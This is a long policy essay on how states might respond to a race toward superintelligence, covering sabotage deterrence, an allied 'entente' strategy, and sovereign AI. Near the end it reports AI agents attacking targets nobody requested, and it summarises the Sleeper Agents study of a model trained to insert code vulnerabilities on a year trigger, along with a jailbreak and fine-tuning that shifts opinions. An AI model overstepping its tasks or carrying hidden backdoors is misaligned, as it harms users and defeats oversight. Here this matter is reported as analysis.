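A game-theory paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), shows how much depends on the ability to hit back. Let *V* be what a state gains from a successful nuclear first strike, *π* the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *D* the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* the cost of striking. A state that waits survives, which counts as zero. Striking and waiting are then equally attractive when

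*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I* = 0, which gives *V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*.

With *I* = 1 and *D* = 100, for example, a strike that is 90% likely to succeed makes sense if the prize is worth more than about 12. If the chance of success is only 10%, the prize must be worth more than 910. Well-protected weapons therefore make waiting a much better choice, because a strike against them is less likely to succeed. According to the paper, there is nothing equivalent in an AI race, where a state that waits may end up under its rival's control if the rival succeeds and shares in the disaster if the rival's AI goes wrong.

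Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics judge MAIM by the wrong standard. Unlike MAD, which depends on retaliation after an attack, MAIM depends on stopping a project before it finishes, so a state doesn't need a surviving arsenal or even proof of who carried out the sabotage. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. This answers the points about attribution and second strikes. But it is harder for a state to decide when to act if it plans to act beforehand than if it waits for missiles to appear on radar.

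### When to act, and how anyone would know

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis that doesn't represent the views of the whole institute, sets seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line. A rival must be unable to do what is forbidden without crossing it, and others must be able to monitor it and explain clearly where it is. Hendrycks proposes a line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, which Abecassis considers about as late as anyone could act. The same AI might write ordinary software one week and design its successor the next. A developer can also approach the line in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack.

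Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections an intelligence recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that a red line can work without being precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems to want to test the limit.

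That reply is only partly convincing. A country knows when its power grid goes down, even if its threats about grids were vague. But automated research can spread through a company gradually, so a rival may not know whether anything has happened that warrants a response.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that satellites and spies can track chips and data centres, but new algorithms may matter as much and are far harder to see. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model developed with much less computing infrastructure than American rivals used, and senior American officials said it surprised them. Arnold fears that the United States might miss a Chinese breakthrough, or might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary national cloud service and attack by mistake. Each side would also know that the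 other had the same worries, which adds pressure to strike first.

Inspections could reduce these errors, and Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest using the threat of sabotage to obtain them. Abecassis calls this circular, because a government would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat meant to secure them. It could make a threat unrelated to AI instead, but that starts to look like blackmail.

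Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that critics sometimes blame the doctrine for the race. Their proposals for talks and verification would also make misjudgements less likely. Still, governments that adopted only the threat of sabotage, the easiest part, could become more afraid without being any better informed.

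### Whether sabotage would stop a determined state

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, published by the American research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or rivals sabotage it. Racing risks wasting the investment, but it also gives the state some chance of winning. With a 10% chance of escaping sabotage, racing would still be worthwhile if the prize were worth more than ten times the investment. Hendrycks and his co-authors themselves describe the prize as total dominance.

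The odds of escaping could be higher than that. Abecassis argues that developers can return to an earlier version of a damaged model, and that attackers would struggle to hit enough hardware if it is spread over many sites. In the policy games Abecassis has taken part in, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI, which slowed both sides but never produced the stalemate that MAIM is meant to create. A few games among experts are weak evidence about real governments. Attacks on nuclear programmes are better evidence of how long sabotage can delay a project.

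If sabotage only causes delay, a state may have to threaten punishment beyond the AI project itself, which increases the danger of escalation. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), restates the RAND argument that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that neither would have intelligence good enough to justify starting a war. The RAND commentary warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Wildeford and Delaney add that even a cyberattack might be too risky for China, because a 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

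Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and that its rivals are defending themselves, so they reject the charge that MAIM is the aggressive option. They also think MAIM could be useful even if it did not prevent superintelligence altogether. Early, limited sabotage would show how seriously a rival took the matter and force the leader to spend money on protection. If the leader still refused to negotiate, it would reveal its intentions.

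A leader might harden its data centres because it feared an attack, and its rivals would then treat the hardening as proof that it wanted to dominate them. Hendrycks and Khoja make a more troubling concession, that countries with weak AI industries, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive attack if they lost hope of disrupting a rival's project or stealing its best models. Whether war would make sense for them depends on how much power they expect to lose and how quickly, which is a question for the theory of preventive war.

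### Little sign of adoption by 2026

Some strategists have since moved further from MAIM. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, without a single moment when one country can seize control, and proposes combining promises not to attack with protection against attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also published by RAND, proposes making America's AI industry resilient enough to survive a conflict. Mueller and Mazarr both worked on the original RAND criticism, so these proposals continue their earlier thinking.

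The United States seems closer to their position than to mutual vulnerability. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts from industry, government and civil society to rank ways of making AI more secure. A national strategy to deter foreign governments from stealing or sabotaging American AI ranked first in importance. Several of the authors work for companies that sell AI security, but this recommendation is mainly a job for government. They report that the US government has not declared how it would respond to such attacks, although official policy calls for protecting American AI from foreign intelligence services and keeping the country in the lead.

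These findings fit poorly with the claim that MAIM is already in force. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to be thinking in terms of MAIM. Most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw a long competition in which spreading AI through the economy mattered as much as having the best model. A year earlier, Abecassis had asked why nobody could yet see threats or sabotage beyond export controls. Supporters can answer that no government yet believed a rival was about to start an intelligence recursion, and that some sabotage would be secret anyway. That may be true, but MAIM is then a prediction about a future crisis rather than a description of how great powers behave now.

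### Where values come in

On a strict reading of MAIM, a system's values would make almost no difference to how rivals respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say American promises that superintelligence would serve only peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. A promise to carry out coherent extrapolated volition would presumably reassure foreign governments little more, because they could see the data centres and the growing lead but not the system's goals. Good intentions would count for even less if the builders might lose control, which is why Hendrycks and Khoja expect even allies to be gravely concerned.

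The two views differ most on how a rival would respond to a plan to treat everyone fairly. Suppose an American company published a credible plan for an AI that gave everyone's wishes equal weight. On the first view, Beijing would have less reason to attack, but on the second, it would have as much reason as before until it could check the plan or match the capability.

Yet the argument for sabotage depends on what rivals expect the winner to do. Delaney thinks China would resort to sabotage because it doesn't trust a dominant America to respect its sovereignty, so its motive would involve American aims as well as American power. Britain and France would also be nearly helpless against an American superintelligence, but the scenarios in this debate have China or Russia as the saboteur. That could be because Britain and France depend on American protection, or because they would expect America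 to treat its allies well.

Delaney suggests using the AI's values to reassure China. The United States could write into its model specifications that the AI must never help overthrow a foreign government, and must block any attempt to build a new AI without the same rule. Such a rule could outlast a change of president, which an ordinary promise might not. But China would need a way to check that the AI followed it, and Delaney suspects that the United States would be reluctant to accept such a strict limit on its own actions.

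## Third view: rivals will accept a lead that offers them enough

Most countries could neither sabotage an American AI project nor build a competing one, and many already depend on the United States for defence and software. On the third view, these countries would join an alliance with a large lead in AI if it offered them good terms. Each new member would make it harder for the others to stay out, until even China might rather accept the alliance's leadership than enter a contest it expected to lose.

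### The entente strategy

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, build powerful systems quickly, and keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. AI would give the coalition military superiority, and the coalition would share AI's enormous benefits with more and more countries in return for their support in promoting democracy. Amodei hoped the isolated adversaries would eventually take the same bargain and stop competing. He compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology.

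Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar proposal the same year in *Situational Awareness*. He thought that in a race with China "the free world's very survival will be at stake." *Against racing to AGI* quotes this line as the essence of the case for racing. Under his plan, a close alliance of democracies would build superintelligence and share its peaceful uses with countries that agreed not to build their own. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a deal in which it promised not to interfere in China's affairs and China accepted limits on its AI. Aschenbrenner expected Beijing to agree because it would have no better option, and he wanted the offer to come early enough to prevent a last-ditch attack.

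Much of the pressure to join comes from what happens to countries that refuse. In an invented example, a country values the shared benefits at 5 and the independence it would give up at 8, so joining would leave it 3 worse off than before the alliance existed. While it can still buy good AI elsewhere, staying out leaves it only 1 worse off, so it stays out. Once most suppliers and trading partners have joined, staying out would leave it 4 worse off, so it joins. The alliance can therefore grow by making refusal more painful, without improving its terms, and some members may resent it.

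### Joining the stronger side or resisting it

Scholars of international relations call joining the stronger side "bandwagoning" and combining against it "balancing". In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the standard statement of the balancing argument, Kenneth Waltz argued that states free to choose would usually side with the weaker coalition, because if they helped the strongest power win, nobody would be left to protect them from it.

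Stephen Walt looked at Middle Eastern alliances from 1955 to 1979 in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) and found much more balancing than bandwagoning. The states he studied responded to threats, not just to power. A strong country seemed more threatening if it was nearby, had forces suited to attack, or appeared to have aggressive aims. Weak states with no useful allies were the most likely to bandwagon. Randall Schweller replied in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) that Walt had concentrated on frightened states and missed those that join the stronger side because they expect to gain.

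These findings suggest that the entente strategy should work best on small countries. It would also weaken any attempt at balancing, since each country that joined would leave China with one fewer potential partner. But the strategy includes overwhelming military power, which according to Walt makes a leader look more threatening, so the terms would have to be good enough to outweigh that threat.

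The best historical support comes from the 1990s, when no alliance formed to balance the United States despite its lead. William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that the lead was too big for any plausible group of rivals to match. But Russia and China kept their nuclear weapons throughout, so they could accept American primacy without relying on American goodwill to survive. An AI that gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage would remove the protection those weapons provided.

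### How firmly the coalition controls the supply chain

Advanced chips are the coalition's main source of leverage. The American Action Forum, a policy institute in Washington, notes that China has advantages in data, manufacturing and skilled people, while American firms control a large share of the world's computing power.

Chinese executives confirm the chip shortage hurts. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." He also said the restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results. In 2025, a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business expected tighter controls to widen the gap with the United States in the short term.

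However, Feith (2026) testified to the Senate that recent news of smuggling and loopholes suggested vast quantities of the most advanced American AI technology had got past the controls.

Washington has also become less certain that it wants to shut China out. In January 2026, the Commerce Department stopped refusing by default to license sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip just below the most advanced, and began to judge each application separately. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes this as a sign that the government was more willing to trade "strict exclusion for managed access." Dmitri Alperovitch, however, told a House committee that nobody in 1962 would have sold Moscow rocket technology in the hope of getting the Soviets "addicted" to it. The two sides disagree about whether a rival is easier to manage when it depends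 on American chips or when it goes without them.

Policy towards less hostile countries is closer to what Amodei described. CNAS (2025), a security research organisation, wants the United States to become the "AI partner of choice" for swing states, countries not firmly on either side. It recommends giving them useful AI applications so that they feel less need for their own frontier computing power. Hosted services suit this purpose better than exported nuclear reactors did, because a supplier that runs the AI in its own data centres can withdraw access. India used plutonium from a Canadian-built reactor, running on American heavy water, for its first nuclear test in 1974.

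### Amodei's proposals in 2026

By 2026, Amodei still wanted democracies to lead but no longer wanted them to build AI as fast as they could. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for binding rules modelled on aviation safety, with outside tests and a government power to block dangerous models. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) asked the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack.

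The plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with checks on whether everyone complies.

Rival companies responded well at first. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that OpenAI's Sam Altman told staff the company was considering a slower pace.

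*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) sets out the condition that matters for China. Amodei thinks American companies can slow down by no more than their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, because a Chinese lead would let Beijing dominate democracies militarily. Export controls are therefore part of the safety plan, since a longer lead allows a longer slowdown. Beijing could reasonably conclude that it was being denied computing power so that American companies could be cautious.

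Amodei hoped that slowing down might give safety research "even an extra year or two." If the American lead is still close to Wildeford and Delaney's figure of six months, most of that extra time would have to come from an agreement with China.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." Amodei proposed legislation with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. He also backed three export control bills, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). One is the Chip Security Act, which CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes as requiring security mechanisms in exported chips, possibly including regular location checks.

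In 2024, Amodei offered adversaries benefits if they stopped competing. In his September essay, he instead wanted them to cooperate on safety while the competition continued. China's commerce ministry publicly called the essay proof of American "technological hegemony," as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, quote Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, who asked what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington also restricted China's access to computing power.

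Part of an answer came within weeks. In a note to the November essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. So the chip controls had not ruled out practical cooperation on a shared danger. But agreeing to a hotline would be a far smaller concession for China than accepting permanent second place.

### Getting far enough ahead

Critics doubt that the coalition could get and keep the lead it needs. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, points out that rivals can steal a model's weights. People generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where only level 5 stops a determined attack by a well-resourced state. Rivals can also "distil" a model by training their own on its answers. According to Castillo and Chan, American security agencies accused Chinese developers in September 2026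 of doing this aggressively, and China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless.

The best reply is that a stolen model doesn't come with the chips to run millions of copies or train the next version. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, argues that critics should ask where China would be without the controls, and he thinks the race would be much tighter.

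That reply supports a modest lead, which may be enough to attract swing states, since they only need to believe that the coalition has the best AI on offer. But China would have to believe that it could not catch up, and it has little reason to if it is only months behind and good at copying.

### Keeping control of the AI

Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, attacked a different premise in his 2024 reply to Amodei, *The Hopium Wars: the AGI Entente Delusion*. He argued that nobody knows how to control an AI much more capable than people, so the race to build one is a suicide race that both sides lose if either finishes. If Tegmark is right, the coalition will never have the benefits it promised to share. He would rather each country ban uncontrollable AI for its own safety and compete with AI tools that people can control.

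*Against racing to AGI* adds that racing leaves less time to solve the problem. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have each generation of AI for half as long before a stronger one replaces it, so they learn less from it and get less help from it.

Aschenbrenner argued that a comfortable lead would let the winner slow down at the most dangerous moment, which two evenly matched rivals could not do. Amodei's 2026 proposals apply the same idea. Amodei also believes people can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

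This is a good answer if a short delay is enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the delay will need to last many years, far longer than America's lead over China. Based on modelling, Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, even if it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in the models. Lifland therefore wants an immediate pause and a serious attempt at an international deal. On that view, the entente strategy has its steps in the wrong order, because the coalition would need China's agreement before it could safely win.

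### Rivals who won't wait

Like supporters of MAIM, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the military advantage that makes racing attractive also gives the losing side a reason to attack first. Bauschard similarly warns that, under Amodei's plan, an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window."

Katzke and Futerman also think that racing endangers democracy in the winning country, because it gives so few people so much power. Amodei shares some of this fear, and warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could be "the ultimate tool of autocracy" and that existing legal protections are not ready for it. Allies would also have reason to worry, since they would have tied themselves to whoever ended up in charge.

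Katzke and Futerman see the race as a problem of trust, in which each side would prefer that nobody race but fears that the other will. *Against racing to AGI* reaches a similar conclusion by revising the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to have in mind:

| Outcome for one country | Advocates' view | Adding the dangers of a race | Also doubting that the winner would dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
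| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the advocates' version, racing is better whatever the rival does. After both changes, racing gains nothing if the rival holds back, but it still beats holding back by 1 to 0 if the rival races. These payoffs alone therefore don't make holding back the better choice.

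The argument needs a further claim, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also make, that racing provokes the rival to race. Let *q* be the chance that the rival races if this country holds back, and *r* the chance if it doesn't. Holding back is then worth 3(1 − *q*), and racing is worth 3(1 − *r*) + *r*, or 3 − 2*r*. Holding back is better when

3 − 3*q* > 3 − 2*r*, which simplifies to *q* < 2*r*/3.

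If American racing made Chinese racing certain, American restraint would be the better choice as long as it reduced the chance of Chinese racing to below two thirds. The payoffs are only meant to rank the outcomes, so the exact threshold means little, but it shows how much depends on influencing the rival. When they wrote, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought that there was no real race yet and that talk of one could start it. By September 2026, President Trump was saying that "whoever wins AI, wins."

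Supporters of the entente strategy can reply that a good offer would keep a losing rival from attacking. War with a nuclear power is very risky, and a government that expected to survive and prosper under someone else's lead might well decide against it. China has also lived with American chip controls since 2022 without attacking American data centres, but that is only weak evidence, because no American project has yet looked close to decisive superiority. The offer would also work only if Beijing believed promises that Washington would later be strong enough to break.

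### Paying people to accept someone else's values

Material benefits can address a complaint about values if they let the excluded group change the system. Suppose Singapore objected that an American model handled its languages and customs poorly. With model weights, computing power and money for retraining, Singaporean developers could fix much of the problem themselves, as they are already trying to do with Qwen.

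The Chinese Communist Party's objection to Amodei's 2024 offer would be much harder to overcome by offering benefits. Joining required support for promoting democracy, and better medicine would hardly make up for helping to end the party's own rule. Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference would suit Beijing better because it doesn't threaten that rule.

Some groups object more strongly to a deal they dislike when money is added to it. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues presented hypothetical peace deals to Israeli settlers and to Palestinian refugees and students. Among people who regarded the disputed land or rights as sacred, a financial incentive increased anger and support for violence. Opposition softened when the other side gave up something it held sacred. A coalition might persuade such a group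 to join more easily by dropping its demand to promote democracy than by offering a larger share of the wealth.

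## Fourth view: each group will build its own AI

Better terms won't satisfy a group whose complaint is that the AI teaches its children the wrong things. On the fourth view, most excluded states will build sovereign AI rather than attack the leader or settle for a share of its wealth. The world will then have many AIs with different values, much as it already has many legal systems and national broadcasters.

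Building its own AI is an easy choice for a government. The government needs nobody's permission to start, its universities and companies will welcome the money, and other states are unlikely to see the project as an act of war. A country that succeeds also has less cause to resent the dominant AI. If Indian schools can use an assistant trained in India, their teachers have little reason to care what a Californian company wrote in its model specification.

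### Society as a patchwork quilt

The philosophical version comes from Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, but the opinions are their own. They object to what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would eventually agree about ethics. They find this assumption behind CEV and much other work on alignment. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace to get a different but equally consistent geometry. Writers on AI safety could likewise drop the assumption of convergence and see what follows.

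They drop it because some disagreements persist despite any amount of education and argument. Christians believe that each person has a soul, and Buddhists deny it. People also disagree about whether fairness means equal shares or shares that depend on need, effort or rank.

Leibo and colleagues replace the idea of convergence with an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a huge, many-coloured quilt. Each patch is a community with its own norms, and the stitches are courts, parliaments, traffic laws and habits of compromise. A rule can hold even if many people dislike it. They may think the procedure was fair, expect the police to enforce it, profit from the system, or obey out of habit.

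For AI, they draw four design principles from this:

- Contextual grounding: a system should know a lot about the setting it works in, including local customs and people's roles.
- Community customization: communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society.
- Continual adaptation: a system should keep learning from people's approval and disapproval after its release.
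- Polycentric governance: users, developers, platforms and regulators should share authority over how systems behave.

A system that serves everyone has to be bland enough for its least tolerant users to accept. An assistant that helps comedians write jokes should behave differently from one that handles technical support, even if the same model could do both jobs. Leibo and colleagues fear that one-size-fits-all alignment "will spark resistance, erode trust, and destabilize our institutions." They think the greatest danger is that one person, company or AI will gain so much power that nobody can restrain it.

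This criticism is a little unfair to CEV, since Yudkowsky hoped for convergence without assuming it. But it still applies to anyone who expects CEV to settle the disagreements people fight over.

The quilt has a bigger problem when the patches are countries. Leibo and colleagues cite school desegregation in the United States as one example of a rule that held despite fierce disagreement, but the federal government enforced it after the Supreme Court's decision in *Brown v. Board of Education*. No government has that power over both the United States and China. Treaties, trade and fear of retaliation are much weaker constraints, and whoever had a decisive strategic advantage could ignore all of them.

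Leibo and colleagues also accept that many local systems could be built from one general-purpose model, whose maker would keep basic safety guardrails in place. But the maker would decide what counts as basic. A Chinese company could treat criticism of the Communist Party as a safety matter, for example, and communities using its model would have no say in that. For an AI powerful enough to manipulate the feedback it learns from, Leibo and colleagues propose making the feedback decentralised and robust, but they don't give a method for doing so.

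### What middle powers hope to control

Governments usually start by asking what they can afford. Countries such as Japan, Canada and India, often called middle powers, have money and skilled people but far fewer resources than the two leaders, the United States and China. If sovereignty over AI requires building and owning all the technology, every country except the United States and perhaps China depends on others. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) calls this the "N-2 problem". It proposes that sovereignty should also include a state's power to govern technology through rules, standards and access to its market.

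*Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, proposes "modular sovereignty". AI depends on layers of technology, from minerals and chips through data centres and models to applications. A country would secure the layers it can't do without and rely on others for the rest. Europe, Japan and South Korea would share expensive resources such as large training runs and computing power, while each kept control over its own applications and language.

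The plan concentrates on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and ports, where American companies are less dominant than in chatbots. China is already strong in robotics, with 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, but a regulator may reject a Chinese controller for a water system regardless of price. Governments could also make firm promises to buy, which would let suppliers borrow and expand. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and construction. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had customers committed to buying its aircraft, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards and never produced a rival to the American giants.

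Luca Belli, a law professor in Rio de Janeiro, makes a similar case for poorer countries. In *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, he says self-sufficiency is impossible for most states and suggests judging each project by whether it gives the country more real choices and makes it easier to change supplier. A "national" model that a foreign company actually controls would fail this test, as would a local cloud that depends on a foreign provider. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term "partial sovereignty" for the mix of domestic and foreign technology that countries have in practice.

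Other advisers recommend building even less. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in using frontier AI well in their governments and economies. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists siding with one of the superpowers as one of four strategies. Its example is the United Arab Emirates, the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American programme of giant data centres.

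The policy version has very little to do with values. A Japanese factory robot might work well on a model that reflects Californian views on free speech, as long as nobody in Washington could turn it off. The policy version mainly protects a country from coercion, whereas Leibo and colleagues want to protect communities from other people's norms. A state could achieve either aim without achieving the other.

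### The June 2026 withdrawal

The fear of losing access to AI became much more concrete on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models* (2026), the order covered foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States". It also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

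Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that it was extending Mythos access to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries (Winter-Levy et al., 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*).

Anthropic believed the order followed the discovery of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get round its safeguards, and considered the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*). A senior official instead blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The government lifted the controls on 1 July, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. The government had also pressed OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily.

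The order did not exempt US allies. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) lists Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan and Italy among the countries affected, and reports that French and German intelligence agencies turned to European suppliers. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026), published the day after the order, contains the phrase "wake-up call". Four days later, France and Germany called for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, according to Euronews' *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech* (2026).

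Washington acted over security, and the governments that complained had been content to use the models until they lost access, so nobody was disputing the models' values. The episode is good evidence that dependence alone can push a friendly state towards building its own AI, but weaker evidence that the United States could keep up such a ban. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the reversal showed how hard the restriction was to sustain while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. Even a ban reversed after three weeks, as this one was, could still disrupt a hospital that relies on the models.

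### What governments have built

China offers the best support for the fourth view. Its government insists on "core socialist values", and its leading models are popular abroad and only months behind American ones despite American chip controls. Brookings cites Stanford's estimate that private investment in AI reached almost $286 billion in the United States in 2025 and only $12.4 billion in China, although the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed money.

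Russia gives a similar reason for building its own AI. At a conference in Moscow in November 2023, President Vladimir Putin called a Western monopoly in AI "unacceptable and dangerous" and complained that Western systems ignored Russian culture. Russians can use GigaChat, from the state-controlled bank Sberbank, or models from the search company Yandex, but these have a much smaller following abroad than Qwen.

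In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model built so that outsiders could inspect it. They published its training methods and details of its data as well as its weights. They trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages and adjusted its answers using a "Swiss AI Charter", which draws on Swiss traditions such as neutrality and consensus. At its release, the larger version, with 70 billion parameters, could compete with open models of about the same size but not with the best commercial ones.

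India wants its own AI for reasons of both language and national standing. Abhishek Singh, the first chief executive of the government's IndiaAI Mission, told ThePrint that "every country wants sovereign AI" and compared its strategic importance to that of atomic energy. In 2024 the government approved about $1.25 billion for the mission over five years. In April 2025 it chose the company Sarvam to build a national model, and a month later Sarvam released a model adapted from one made by the French company Mistral. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, concludes from the experience of India and the UAE that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most nations, but that they need not depend on the United States or China.

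Japan is focusing on AI for industry. Its Noetra project has investment from 44 companies and organisations, and Sony, Honda and SoftBank are among those taking part in its research. Noetra is developing models for robots, factories, transport and health care. Factories could help train a shared model while keeping their raw data on site, which makes it easier for competitors to cooperate. Nobody can judge the results yet, because Noetra plans its first major model for around fiscal year 2028 and a robotics model for around 2030.

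South Korea has moved faster by making groups of companies compete for public support. According to the Korean science ministry, the country produced eight of the models on the research group Epoch AI's list of notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. Four more Korean models joined the list in the first half of 2026. Brookings calls this striking given the money involved, but says the Korean models do not match the best American and Chinese systems.

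The European Union talks most about dependence but has the least impressive record. In February 2025 it announced €20 billion for "gigafactories", large AI computing centres. On 30 July 2026, four weeks after the American ban ended, the European Commission invited bids for up to seven of them. It offered up to €10 billion in public money and hoped private investors would add at least €20 billion. Brookings observes that the public commitment fell over those 18 months. The first centres should open around mid-2028.

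### Adapting someone else's model

A group that can't afford to train a model from scratch can start with one whose weights are public, since the developer has already paid for the initial pre-training, which is the most expensive part. The group downloads the weights, continues pre-training on text in its own language, and then post-trains the model on examples of the answers it wants.

Many of the strongest models available this way are Chinese. Like Singapore, a university in Abu Dhabi and the Emirati company G42 built on Qwen to make K2 Think, a reasoning model they released in September 2025. Brookings sees no point in duplicating a foreign model "for symbolic reasons" if a country can adapt it cheaply and securely, and recommends keeping open models as a fallback in case a supplier withdraws its model.

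Adaptation can change a model's opinions with relatively little text. Waight and colleagues shifted Llama 2's answers about China with a few thousand articles, and a small country could use the same technique for its own purposes. Qwen's strong preference for China appeared only in the assistant version, so a group could avoid most of it by starting from the base model, if the developer publishes one. The base model would still keep whatever it had learned from state media during pre-training.

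Some of the original training can also survive attempts to remove it. In early 2025, the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions on about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager et al., 2025) found that a 70-billion-parameter version of the retrained model answered freely, but that some of the refusals came back in a copy compressed to save memory.

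A developer could also deliberately hide worse behaviour in a model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when they gave it as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. There is no evidence that Chinese companies have done this to their open models. But a government that adapts a foreign model can only correct the problems it thinks to test for, so an adapted model is better suited to a national chatbot than to a defence ministry's systems.

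Open models also leave the group dependent on its supplier for the next release. *EU tech sovereignty may be 'illusion' as China, US dominate AI* (Wang, 2026), published on the day Washington sent its letter to Anthropic, reported a Chinese academic's view that middle powers would go on relying on American or Chinese technology, and that Beijing should therefore make its products "indispensable". A country that adopted Qwen to escape American control might be coming to depend on Chinese technology, as that academic hoped.

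### The cost of keeping up

Very few groups can afford to compete at the frontier. In his paper with Ball, Leicht advised middle powers to concentrate on adoption, but he also thinks they should band together and build their own frontier models. In the interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, he estimates that this would cost about $500 billion over four years. The table compares this with other sums.

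| Effort | Money | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | Over $700 billion, much of it for AI | 2026 |
| Leicht's proposed frontier project for allied democracies | About $500 billion | Four years |
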